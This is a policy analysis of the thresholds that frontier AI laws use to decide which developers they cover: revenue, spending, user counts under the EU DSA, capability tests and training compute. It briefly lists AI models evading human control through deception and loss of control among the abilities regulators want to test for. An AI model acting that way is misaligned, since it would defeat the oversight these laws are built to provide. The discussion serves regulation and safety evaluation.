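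In the large tier, spending mostly determines which developers are covered, because the revenue threshold is low. It is $50 million over three years, or about $17 million a year, roughly one-thirtieth of what SB 53 requires for its heavier duties. A developer with one modestly successful product would meet it. The revenue condition matters more in the top tier, where the threshold averages about $1.7 billion a year, compared with $3.3 billion for spending.

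Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and one of the bill's sponsors, said it was aimed at the handful of companies building the most powerful models and would leave start-ups alone, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. The second step up suits the cost of the duties, because a very large developer would have to retain an outside body with access to its unredacted records at any time, which would be much more expensive and intrusive than a yearly audit.

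A three-year window covers steady spenders that an annual test would miss. A company that spends $400 million a year would never reach $1 billion in a single year, but it would reach the three-year threshold after two and a half years. Because the window counts only past spending, however, it delays coverage of new companies. A laboratory that starts with a budget of $3 billion a year would take four months to spend $1 billion, and the bill would then allow it another 90 days to publish a safety framework. Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording would cover the laboratory from the start, based on its planned budget.

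The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a draft federal statute by Ball (2025), uses the same threshold of $1 billion over 36 months and also includes affiliates. It sets no minimum revenue or compute that a developer must reach before it has to publish a safety framework.

The two texts also count different spending. Ball's draft counts only spending on frontier AI research and on the data, staff and services for it, and excludes general overheads. The bill counts all spending on AI development, training, modification, security and evaluation. A carmaker's work on self-driving software would count towards the bill's total but probably not towards Ball's. The bill's size tests would apply to the carmaker only if it also trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations.

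### Anthropic's either-or test

Under Anthropic's proposal, a developer above the compute threshold would be covered if it had either $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion a year in AI research spending. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic says these figures are meant to capture very large developers. Because the proposal's compute threshold is a tenth of the one in the American state laws, exempting small firms would depend more on the revenue and spending test.

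Anthropic has an interest in this rule, even though the rule would apply to it. In its 2025 letter supporting SB 53, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced, the company wrote that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed. It also argued that without the law, competition might push laboratories to cut back their safety programmes. Similar rules might therefore require little change from Anthropic while binding competitors that do less. But a size test exempts smaller rivals, so the proposal does not look like an attempt to burden newcomers.

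The next table applies four rules to imaginary developers. Each developer has trained a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and its annual revenue and spending have stayed constant for three years.

| Developer | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act bill | Anthropic's proposal | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with no sales; $2 billion a year on AI research | Lighter duties | Lowest tier | Covered | Covered |
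| Young AI company with $40 million in sales; $500 million a year on AI research | Lighter duties | Large tier | Not covered | Not covered |
| Retailer with $20 billion in sales, none from AI; $200 million a year on AI research | Heavier duties | Lowest tier | Not covered | Not covered |
| AI company with $6 billion in sales; $8 billion a year on AI research | Heavier duties | Very large tier | Covered | Covered |

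The rules agree about the last company, which is the kind that their drafters had in mind. They disagree about the other three.

### A laboratory with nothing to sell

The laboratory in the first row has the money and computing power to build a dangerous model, yet it avoids the heavier duties under both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act bill. In California, the gap is widest for models used in-house, because only developers above the revenue threshold have to report on the risks of that use. A laboratory that keeps its best model for its own research may stay below the threshold because it doesn't sell the model.

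Under the lighter duties, the state would learn little about such a laboratory. It must issue a transparency report only when it releases a model. Before then, officials would probably hear about it only if it had a serious safety incident or an employee reported a danger.

The problem can persist after sales begin, because SB 53 uses revenue from the preceding calendar year. If the laboratory launched a product in January 2027 and earned $2 billion from it by December, the heavier duties would not begin until January 2028.

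A revenue test would cover many of the laboratories that spend billions, because they will soon need either customers or a wealthy owner, and an owner's revenue counts if it controls the laboratory. But the test can miss an independent laboratory that investors fund for several years, which is long enough to train more than one generation of models.

Anthropic proposes making research spending an alternative to revenue. This would close the gap with little risk of burdening small firms, since a company that spends $1 billion a year on research is not small. The summary of the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Lori Trahan's office does not explain why a developer that has spent $1 billion on AI should also need $50 million in sales before it must have a safety framework.

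### Large companies with small AI projects

The retailer in the third row is an example of the opposite error, covering a company that shouldn't be covered. The California working group warned that company-level thresholds may bring in established firms from other industries that are "simply exploring the use of AI".

That objection is strong against a revenue test alone but weaker against SB 53, which applies its revenue test only after a developer has passed the compute threshold. A company that uses 10^26 operations to train a general-purpose model is doing more than exploring AI. The model also poses the same risk whether the company earns its revenue from groceries or chatbots, and a retailer with $20 billion in sales can afford to comply.

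Lawmakers who still want to exempt the retailer could count only revenue from AI, or count spending on AI. Anthropic's proposal uses both measures. The working group's criticism is weaker against them because they are specific to the AI industry.

### Small companies with dangerous models

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, told the committee that SB 53 should focus on the model's risk, not the developer's size. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek, an example the working group had already used, as proof that a small firm can build an influential and potentially risky model. They also wrote that the bill applied only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue, which overstated the exemption because the September amendments gave smaller frontier developers the lighter duties.

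Relying on compute instead could also miss developers like DeepSeek, which became famous for building strong models with much less computing than its American rivals reportedly used. If such a developer stayed below 10^26 operations, removing the revenue test would not bring it under the law.

In its letter, Anthropic defended the exemption by arguing that smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models. This is reasonable as a claim about averages, but a single exception could be enough to cause a catastrophe. SB 53's compute threshold also weakens the argument, because every developer that the revenue test exempts has already trained a very large model.

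The better defence is that expensive duties should fall on companies that can afford them, while cheap ones can apply to every developer above the compute threshold. The strength of this defence depends largely on what the cheap duties include. Under SB 53, a smaller frontier developer's transparency report must include details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, and a way to contact the company. The developer does not have to disclose whether anyone tested the model for dangerous abilities. The FRONTIER Act bill would require frontier developers of every size to include information on risk assessments in their reports.

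## The case for measuring reach: user numbers

A developer's revenue is a poor guide to how many people use its models, because many of them may pay nothing. A law concerned with effects on the public can count the users themselves, as the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) does for online platforms and search engines. When one of these services has at least 45 million average monthly active recipients in the EU, the European Commission designates it as "very large" and its provider takes on extra duties. ("Recipient" is the Act's word for a user.)

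The provider must assess and reduce the risks its service poses to society, including to children, users' mental well-being, elections and public security. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) also lists requirements for independent audits, data access for outside researchers and a public archive of advertisements. Fines can reach 6 percent of worldwide annual revenue, according to The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*.

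### Why the number of users matters

The DSA uses reach as a proxy for harm to society. The European Commission's *Report on the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025) justifies this on the grounds that very large services cause risks that differ in scope and impact from those of smaller ones, and that a provider's failure to control these risks can affect people in many countries at once. The threshold equals about a tenth of the EU's population. The Commission must adjust it if the population changes by 5 percent, or roughly 22 million people, from its 2020 level. By October 2025 the population had grown by only 2.7 million.

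This reasoning applies easily to some AI failures. If a chatbot gives the wrong election date to one user in a thousand, it misleads 10 people when it has 10,000 users and 45,000 people when it has 45 million. Mistakes by thousands of human advisers would partly cancel out, but a single model can bias all its users in the same direction.

A user count can also pick up new companies quickly. The Chinese retailer Shein opened its site to outside sellers in the EU in June 2023 and reported 108 million monthly users in February 2024. The Commission designated Shein two months later. The Commission cites this case as evidence that the threshold works, and its 2025 report recommended no change.

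### How companies count

Providers must publish their user numbers at least every six months, as an average over the previous six months, according to the European Commission's *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023). Averaging delays coverage of a fast-growing service. If monthly users rise by 10 million a month from 20 million to 70 million, the six-month average reaches the threshold of 45 million only when the service already has 70 million users.

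For a search engine, an active recipient is someone who submits a query and receives results. WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Requirement to Publish User Numbers* (2023) explains that a person who uses several devices counts once, and that providers may leave out bots if they can identify them. Only people in the EU count, but Lewis Silkin's *Deadline day is tomorrow for the DSA user reporting requirement* points out that the guidance does not settle how to treat people who hide their location with a virtual private network.

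Counting each person once is difficult when people use more than one device. A company could link someone's phone to their laptop by tracking their activity on both, but Allen & Overy's *The European Commission publishes guidance on DSA* notes that the duty to count users does not permit such tracking. The published totals are therefore partly estimates. Amazon published only that its online store had more than 45 million users, according to the EU General Court's (2025) judgment on the store's designation.

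### Disputes over designation

The online fashion shop Zalando sells its own goods alongside those of other merchants. The DSA treats Zalando as a platform only for the other merchants' goods, because Zalando supplies the information about its own. Zalando estimated from the value of those merchants' sales that about 30 million people a month used that part of the shop, but the Commission counted all 83 million visitors.

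The General Court, which hears challenges to Commission decisions, sided with the Commission against Zalando in September 2025. Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen information from other merchants, so the Commission could assume they all had. For some products, Zalando and the merchants shared one product page, and shoppers learned who the seller was only after choosing a size (EU General Court, *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal*, 2025).

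Zalando also argued that the number of users was the wrong test and that a qualitative one would identify risky platforms better. The Court replied that a marketplace with 45 million users can spread dangerous or illegal products to a significant part of the population. Garot writes in *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)* that the judges seemed to accept that some kinds of platform pose greater risks than others of the same size. A user count does not measure that difference. Zalando appealed to the EU's highest court in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*.

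The Court defines an active recipient broadly, so a platform has to include people who saw its content but never registered, bought anything or accepted cookies. It may leave out accidental visits, and the minimum length of a real visit can range from 3 to 45 seconds depending on the service. Garot reports that the Court tolerates overcounting because designation depends only on whether a service has passed 45 million active recipients, whereas undercounting would defeat the law's purpose.

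A single choice of counting method can decide whether a service near the threshold is covered. Stripchat, a pornography site, had about 62 million unique visitors a month by the Commission's figures. Its owner subtracted 49 percent for people who left after viewing one page, which gave about 31 million. The Commission objected that the unique-visitor figure already excluded most of these people. After the Commission designated the site, the owner revised its count to 37 million.

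The General Court accepted the Commission's approach on October 14, 2026, and held that the later revision came too late to matter. Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the Commission had still not adopted a binding counting method by November. The Court found that the law was certain enough to apply without one.

Meta and TikTok won separate cases over the supervisory fee that the Commission charges designated services, which depends on their exact user numbers. The Court annulled their fees because the Commission had set its method for counting users in individual decisions instead of a general rule. The Commission has appealed.

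### ChatGPT

OpenAI publishes an EU user count for ChatGPT's search features. The first two figures in the table come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, the third from Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), the fourth from Search Engine Journal, and the latest from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

| End of reporting period | Average monthly recipients of ChatGPT search in the EU |
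|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

By October 2025 the published count was well over twice the threshold, but the Commission still had to decide whether ChatGPT was a service the threshold applies to. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets users search, in principle, all websites. ChatGPT writes an answer instead of returning a list of links as a traditional search engine does. A February 2026 Verfassungsblog post argued that the definition should depend on what the service does for its users, an interpretation that would include ChatGPT.

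On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, relying on OpenAI's own declaration that the service had at least 45 million users (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that this was the first such designation of an AI chatbot. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, about 15 months after the end of the period in which ChatGPT's average user count first passed the threshold.

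The Commission could have classified ChatGPT as a platform instead. According to The Next Web, platform law generally protects companies from liability for material their users upload. That classification could have suggested that ChatGPT's answers were someone else's material, and given OpenAI an argument for the same protection.

The search label may leave much of the service outside the strictest duties. The Next Web, drawing on reporting by Politico, reports that a request for a list of candidates in a local election should be covered, while a conversation about whom to vote for may not be. Christel Schaldemose, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the DSA, said that emotional dependence and manipulative design in the chatbot itself fall outside the strictest duties.

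Vermeulen and Lemoine are more hopeful. The DSA requires a provider to assess risks from its service and "related systems", and they see a case for including the chat function. The Commission has made similar distinctions between the functions of other services. It designated the messaging app Snapchat for its social networking. For WhatsApp, it counted the users of public channels (51.7 million, according to WKZO) and did not extend the designation to private messages.

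The Commission might also treat the same model differently in a different product. A Commission source told Agence Europe that the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been built into a social network, as xAI's chatbot Grok is (*ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*). A user threshold is simple to state, but the Commission must decide where one service ends and another begins before it can apply one.

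### Harms that need many users, and harms that need none

Manipulation, repeated errors and dependence tend to do more damage as a service gains users. A chatbot that favours one candidate and changes the vote of one user in a thousand could decide a close national election, but only if enough voters use it.

User numbers are a cruder measure of dependence. Someone who submits one query a month counts the same under the DSA as someone who talks to a chatbot for three hours a day. A companion app with two million devoted users could therefore cause more dependence than a search tool with 50 million occasional ones. Utah's failed HB 286 would have set a much lower threshold for chatbots, at one million monthly users.

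Help with a weapon requires only one user. The size of the audience still has some bearing on the danger, because a larger one is more likely to include someone who wants such help. If each user has a probability *p* of being such a person, the chance of at least one among *N* users is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With *p* at one in ten million, the chance is about 10 percent for a service with a million users and 99 percent for one with 45 million. But the formula assumes that dangerous users choose a service at random. They would look for a capable model with weak safeguards, so a small service with such a model could attract more of them than a large service with strong safeguards.

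Some harms can occur before a model has any users. An AI agent might break into another company's computers while its developer is still testing it, or a thief might steal a model before release. The DSA requires designated services to assess new functions before launch if they are likely to have a critical impact on the risks the law covers. That would help with a new feature in ChatGPT, but not with a new laboratory's first product.

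User numbers and training compute therefore suit different dangers. According to The Next Web, the experts advising on the EU's AI Act singled out nuclear and biological weapons, loss of control over models, autonomous hacking and large-scale manipulation. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Politico that the guidance paid less attention to fundamental rights. Harms such as a teenager's dependence on a chatbot could be covered by neither law, and the best argument for a user threshold is that it can cover them.

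### Models that anyone can download

OpenAI can count ChatGPT's users because every query passes through its computers. When a developer releases a downloadable model, anyone can copy the parameters and run the model on their own machine, even without an internet connection. The developer does not receive the queries and cannot see who is running the model.

Zalando at least knew how many people visited its whole site, so the Commission could fall back on that total. Nobody has such a total for a downloadable model. The developer could add software that reports each use, but people can remove that software from their own copies.

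A user threshold can treat equally risky models differently. A company that offers a model to 50 million Europeans through its own website would exceed the threshold. If the company instead let the same people download the model, it might have no user count to publish. The risk could still be greater, because users can remove safeguards from their own copies.

Many of the DSA's duties would fit such a developer poorly anyway, since it has no control over downloaded copies. Its best chance to reduce the risk is before release, when the model has no users yet.

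### Counting downloads or business customers

One possible fix is to count downloads, which the websites that host models can record. But a hospital might download a model once for 5,000 employees, while a programmer might download it 50 times for automated tests and never ask it a question. People also copy models from one another, or modify them and publish them under new names. And a running total of downloads never falls, even after everyone has switched to a newer model.

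Regulators could also count business customers. The EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for dominant online services, uses thresholds of 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users, according to Agence Europe's *General Court annuls designation of Meta as gatekeeper only as regards Marketplace*. An AI developer that sells access to a model on its own servers can count its customers easily because it has contracts with them.

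Deciding who counts as a business user can still be difficult. The Commission used "power sellers" as a proxy for businesses on Marketplace, Facebook's classified ads service. In July 2023 Meta limited how many items each person could list, which might have driven those sellers off the service entirely. The law firm De Bandt reports that the General Court annulled Marketplace's designation in June 2026, partly because the Commission had not explained how businesses could still sell there after the change.

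The number of business customers is also a poor measure of how many people a model reaches. A phone maker that builds a model into 100 million handsets counts as one customer, and so does a shop with three employees. The developer of a downloadable model may not know which businesses use it. A licence could require those businesses to register and report their user numbers, but a company that wanted to avoid attention could ignore the requirement.

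Regulators could instead count the users of each company that runs a downloadable model as an online service. The duties would fall on a company that can monitor its users and add filters but had no part in training the model or deciding to release it. The count would still miss people who run the model on their own machines.

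## The case for measuring capability directly

A new model may be able to guide a novice through making a pathogen before it has any users and before its developer has much revenue. Supporters of a capability trigger would test for that ability and apply the law to any model that has it. Two equally dangerous models would fall under the same rules, even if one took a hundredth as much compute to train.

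Testing models directly removes the need to use compute as a proxy for capability, one of the two proxies behind a compute threshold, so the law would not weaken as developers learned to get more capability from the same amount of compute. *Legal Considerations* expects a capability-based definition to last longer than a compute threshold for this reason, but warns that capability is much harder to measure accurately.

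### The critics of compute thresholds

Much of the evidence for testing capability comes from people arguing against compute thresholds. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer from the Canadian language model developer Cohere, draws on *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), an essay by Sara Hooker, who headed Cohere's research arm at the time.

According to Cohere, Hooker mainly argues that better algorithms and training methods increasingly determine how well a model performs. Developers can remove duplicates and poor material from the training data. After the main training run, they can fine-tune the model to follow instructions, distil a stronger model into it, or connect it to search and other tools. Each step can make the model more capable with little or no extra training compute.

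Cohere supports this with examples of small models that beat large ones. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Training Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations by the standard formula, roughly five times the total for Llama 3 8B. This is good evidence against compute as a measure of capability.

Another of the examples is weaker. Cohere's own Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters but used relatively little compute. Its developers trained BLOOM on only about 366 billion tokens, which took 3.9 × 10^23 operations, about half the total for Llama 3 8B. BLOOM's loss to a smaller model therefore doesn't show that compute is a bad predictor of capability.

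Cohere recommended alternative or additional ways to choose models for scrutiny, thresholds that move over time, and clearer rules for counting operations, but it did not ask lawmakers to replace compute with capability tests. It also argued that risk depends on how people use a model and how much safety work the developer has done. That argument counts against a capability trigger too, because a strong model with good safeguards may be less dangerous than a weaker one with none.

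Cohere's July 2024 primer complained that existing models were unlikely to meet the thresholds then in force. This was soon out of date, because Meta released Llama 3.1 405B that same month, trained with nearly four times the compute set by the European threshold.

The point about distillation has held up better. Cravath's *Artificial Intelligence Industry Developments* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of using 25,000 fraudulent accounts to collect roughly 29 million exchanges with Claude models and improve Alibaba's own models. If the accusation is true, Alibaba made its models more capable using computing that Anthropic had paid for, and that computing would not count toward Alibaba's total under a compute threshold.

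The critics have had little effect on American statutes, since California, New York and Illinois all adopted a threshold of 10^26 operations after the primer appeared. The federal government moved towards measuring capability in 2026, but only for a voluntary scheme.

A capability trigger can be a score on a general benchmark, a threshold for one dangerous ability, or an official's judgment on several criteria.

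### A score on a general benchmark

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks, and an index combines the results of several benchmarks into one number. A law could cover every model that scores above a set level. Developers already run many such tests, so the extra cost could be small.

The May 2024 version of California's SB 1047 came close to this design. One clause covered models likely to perform as well on commonly used benchmarks as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. But the clause depended on expected performance, so a developer could have applied it before training ended.

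Nobody knew how well the 2024 model would perform, since it did not yet exist. According to *Legal Considerations*, the most capable models of the time had used 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer. A developer would have had to estimate the score of this larger model and then decide whether its own model would match it. Naming the benchmark and the passing score would solve that problem, though a fixed score can lose its meaning as models improve or train on the questions.

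A general score is also a poor measure of any particular danger. Suppose a law sets the threshold at 80 out of 100. One model scores 85 because it excels at law and mathematics, but it can answer almost no questions about viruses. Another, trained mainly on biological sequences, scores 20 but can help design a pathogen. The law would cover only the first model. A general score is better for finding models so advanced that they may have abilities nobody has thought to test.

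### A threshold for one dangerous ability

A law can instead name the abilities that cause concern. President Biden's 2023 order did this in the first of its two definitions, which gave three examples: substantially helping non-experts with weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception.

The definition applied even if the developer had added safeguards to block these uses. That makes sense for a trigger, because users may find ways around safeguards, and anyone who steals the parameters can try to remove them. The quality of the safeguards can still affect what the law requires once a model meets the trigger.

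To test whether a model could help people make weapons, researchers can give people a harmless task that requires similar skills and let only some of them use the model. Suppose 10 of 100 novices succeed with ordinary internet access and 25 of 100 with the model. A regulator must decide whether 15 more successes per hundred is a substantial difference. The Biden order did not set a figure for what counts as substantial.

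Developers already use capability thresholds in their own safety frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies agreed to set thresholds above which they would consider a severe risk intolerable unless they took adequate steps to reduce it. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical, for each type of danger it tracks. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, given suitable tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. The framework requires OpenAI to have adequate safeguards before releasing a model at either level, and also during development if the model is Critical.

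GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI announced the designation on September 1, 2026, and began releasing the model to selected customers two days later. The designation led OpenAI to reserve the model's full cyber abilities for a small group of testers, but did not stop the release.

The main advantage of this design is that the duties can match the danger. A model that is good at hacking but poor at biology can have strict controls on cyber requests without also needing controls on biological ones.

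But a law can't simply copy a company's framework. OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, tested its own model and decided what the results meant. A company in that position has a financial reason to place borderline results at the lower level, especially if the higher one would delay a release. Anthropic proposes that developers regularly hire at least one qualified independent evaluator, starting within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would examine the models, see the unredacted risk report and publish a review of it. But Anthropic says a mature industry of independent evaluators does not yet exist.

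### An official's judgment on several criteria

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk based on seven criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, performance on benchmarks and the number of registered users. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

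A developer can't escape this kind of trigger by keeping one number just below a threshold. The Commission could designate a cheaply trained model that did well on tests, or give less weight to a high score that seemed irrelevant to the danger. But this flexibility makes the outcome harder to predict, because two experts could apply all seven criteria to the same model and disagree.

The criteria also go beyond capability, since a model doesn't become better at anything when its users double.

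### The US executive order of June 2026

President Trump's June 2 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, combines a threshold for one dangerous ability with an official's decision. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) describes the order as a response to new models, particularly Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, that could far outpace people at finding and exploiting software flaws.

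Section 3(a) of the order requires several agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the determination after consulting other officials. The order has no threshold for compute, revenue, spending or users, so its definition depends entirely on capability. However, the definition covers only cyber capability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping people make biological weapons would fall outside it.

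Coverage does not create a legal duty. The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, wrote that the scheme was meant only for models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", according to Federal News Network. The order contains no such test. If officials apply one, a very capable model might escape coverage because its predecessor was nearly as good.

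The White House finished the details of its AI framework in August but did not publish them. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), citing people briefed on the document, reports that it defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The document does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

The requirement that a model be closed-source is unrelated to capability, since a developer can release the parameters of a powerful model as easily as those of a weak one. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) notes that the requirement excludes leading Chinese open models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen. A voluntary American scheme would have had little influence over those companies anyway, but the requirement also excludes American open models.

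The secrecy also makes the threshold hard to check. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. She proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for funding. This would provide a second opinion, though the public still could not see the threshold.

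Officials had restricted particular models before the scheme was ready. On June 12 the government used export controls to make Anthropic stop giving foreigners access to Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, a version of Mythos with safeguards. It lifted the restrictions on June 30, according to Cravath. Also in June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these actions put pressure on developers to join the voluntary scheme. The progressive think tank, a critic of the administration, accepts that the restrictions on Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that the president can decide in secret which models to restrict and by what standard. Adam Conner, who wrote the article, noted in *Lawfare* on October 13 that the framework was still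 unpublished and that it remained unclear which models it covered (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

### The circularity problem

Under a capability trigger, nobody knows whether the law covers a model until someone tests it. If the law's main duty is to test for dangerous abilities, a developer has to perform that duty to find out whether it applies. A developer that runs no tests can also say, perhaps honestly, that it had no reason to think its model was covered.

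*Legal Considerations* points out that testers generally cannot measure a model's capabilities until after training. A capability trigger can still control release, but it is a poor basis for duties that should begin earlier. If a developer needs six weeks to test a finished model and doesn't have to improve security until it gets a bad result, a thief could steal the model during those six weeks.

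The June order has this problem too. It lets developers ask the government whether a model "under development" qualifies, but the threshold is classified and officials share it only "as appropriate". Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that companies wanted an early answer, but officials at the August meeting reportedly encouraged them to submit models as close to public release as possible. Testing a nearly finished model gives a more accurate result but leaves the developer less time to act on it.

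One possible way to limit the cost of evaluation is to give every model a cheap screening test and fully evaluate only those that do well. Suppose developers release 1,000 models a year, and a full evaluation costs $500,000. Fully evaluating them all would cost $500 million. If a $2,000 screening test picked out 30 models for full evaluation, the total would fall to $17 million. Lowering the pass mark so that 100 models went forward would raise the total to $52 million, but fewer dangerous models would be missed.

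Screening would largely address the complaint that capability tests are too expensive for start-ups. It would help less with timing, because even a cheap test can't be run until there is a model to test. Developers could screen partly trained versions to get some warning, but a model may gain an ability late in training, or after release when someone connects it to new tools.

Lawmakers could also require tests only for models that pass another filter, as Anthropic proposes. Its proposal covers only developers that pass its compute threshold and its revenue or spending test. They must test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Capability then determines one of the later duties. A developer must publish a new report on its tests when it releases a model that is materially more capable in one of these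 areas than any covered model it has released before. It must also do so if it releases a comparable model with materially weaker safeguards. This avoids circularity because the developer already has to run the tests.

The filter would still miss some dangerous models. One trained with 5 × 10^24 operations would be below Anthropic's threshold, so nobody would have to test it. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may need less compute over time and says it "may make sense" to add a capability threshold later. The European Commission can already designate a model below the EU's compute threshold, but only if someone notices the model and gathers enough evidence about it.

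A legislature could also presume that a model is covered until tests show otherwise. OpenAI did something similar with Astra. On August 7, more than three weeks before the formal designation, it said it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level and paused internal work that did not meet its strengthened controls, Reuters reported. A law could require the same caution from any developer whose previous model came close to a dangerous level. That developer would know before training began that its next model was presumed covered. A new laboratory would have no previous model, so the law would still need a measure such as compute or planned spending to decide whether to cover its first model.

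## Which metric best tracks dangerous capability

Training compute can stand in for a capability test only if it correlates with capability. The correlation is loose across hundreds of models of very different sizes. There was almost no correlation among four prominent models of early 2025, which were close to the range where a threshold has to separate one developer from another.

### Compute and test scores across 809 models

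Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared training compute with test scores for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The scores came from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge. They calculated compute with the standard formula (6 × parameters × tokens) and fitted this equation to the data:

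log-odds of a correct answer = constant + 0.79 × log10(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The period term covers improvements in methods that spread through the field. The developer term covers a company's lasting advantages, and the remainder is whatever is specific to one model.

The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Adding 0.79 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.2, so a model that gets half the questions right would get about 69 percent right with ten times the compute, if nothing else changed.

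Compute accounted for 32 percent of the variation in scores across all the models, and 45 percent across the 122 from ten major developers. Another 32 to 47 percent remained unexplained, depending on which models the calculation included.

Models from the same developer and period also varied in efficiency, with those at the 10th percentile needing 41 times as much compute as those at the 90th to reach the same test score. At that ratio, an efficient model trained with 2.4 × 10^24 operations would match an inefficient one trained with 10^26. Mertens and colleagues suggest that the gap may be narrower among the largest models, because developers can experiment more easily on small ones.

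The study's best-known result, that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier, sounds much more favourable to compute. Mertens and colleagues got this figure by taking the top model from an early period (Meta's Llama 2 70B) and from a late one (OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and dividing each model's score among the factors in the equation. Compute's share was 77 percent for the early model and 88 percent for the late one. This is good evidence that developers reached higher scores mainly by using more compute, but weak evidence about whether the model with more compute is the more capable of two rivals at the same moment.

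The dataset also leaves out models without a compute figure. In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain (2025) notes that these include many of the top performers, such as OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI, the research institute that published Denain's work, estimates models' training compute and combines their benchmark results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. o1 scores higher than GPT-4.5 on this index, at 142.8 compared with 137.7.

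Newer models tend to use both more compute and better methods, which makes the effect of compute hard to isolate. Epoch AI warns that general capability correlates strongly with both compute and release date. Meta's Llama 3.1 models avoid this problem because they share a developer and a release date. The largest scored 129.1 on the index, while the smallest, which used about a thirtieth of the compute, scored 115.5.

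*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) also found a predictable relationship between training compute and benchmark accuracy. That relationship helps a developer forecast the performance of its own next model, but a legislature has to compare companies that use different methods.

For a threshold, the best result a given amount of compute can produce may matter more than the average. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates this ceiling from the compute used in pre-training, the main phase in which a model learns to predict text. The ceiling stayed fairly stable over time for four of the six tasks examined, but was less stable for the other two. If the ceiling for dangerous abilities were also stable, a regulator could set a threshold below which no model was likely to have them,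 but the study used only ordinary benchmarks.

### Models released at about the same time

The next table uses Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch labels the compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative.

| Model and developer | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 137.7 |
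| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 139.2 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |
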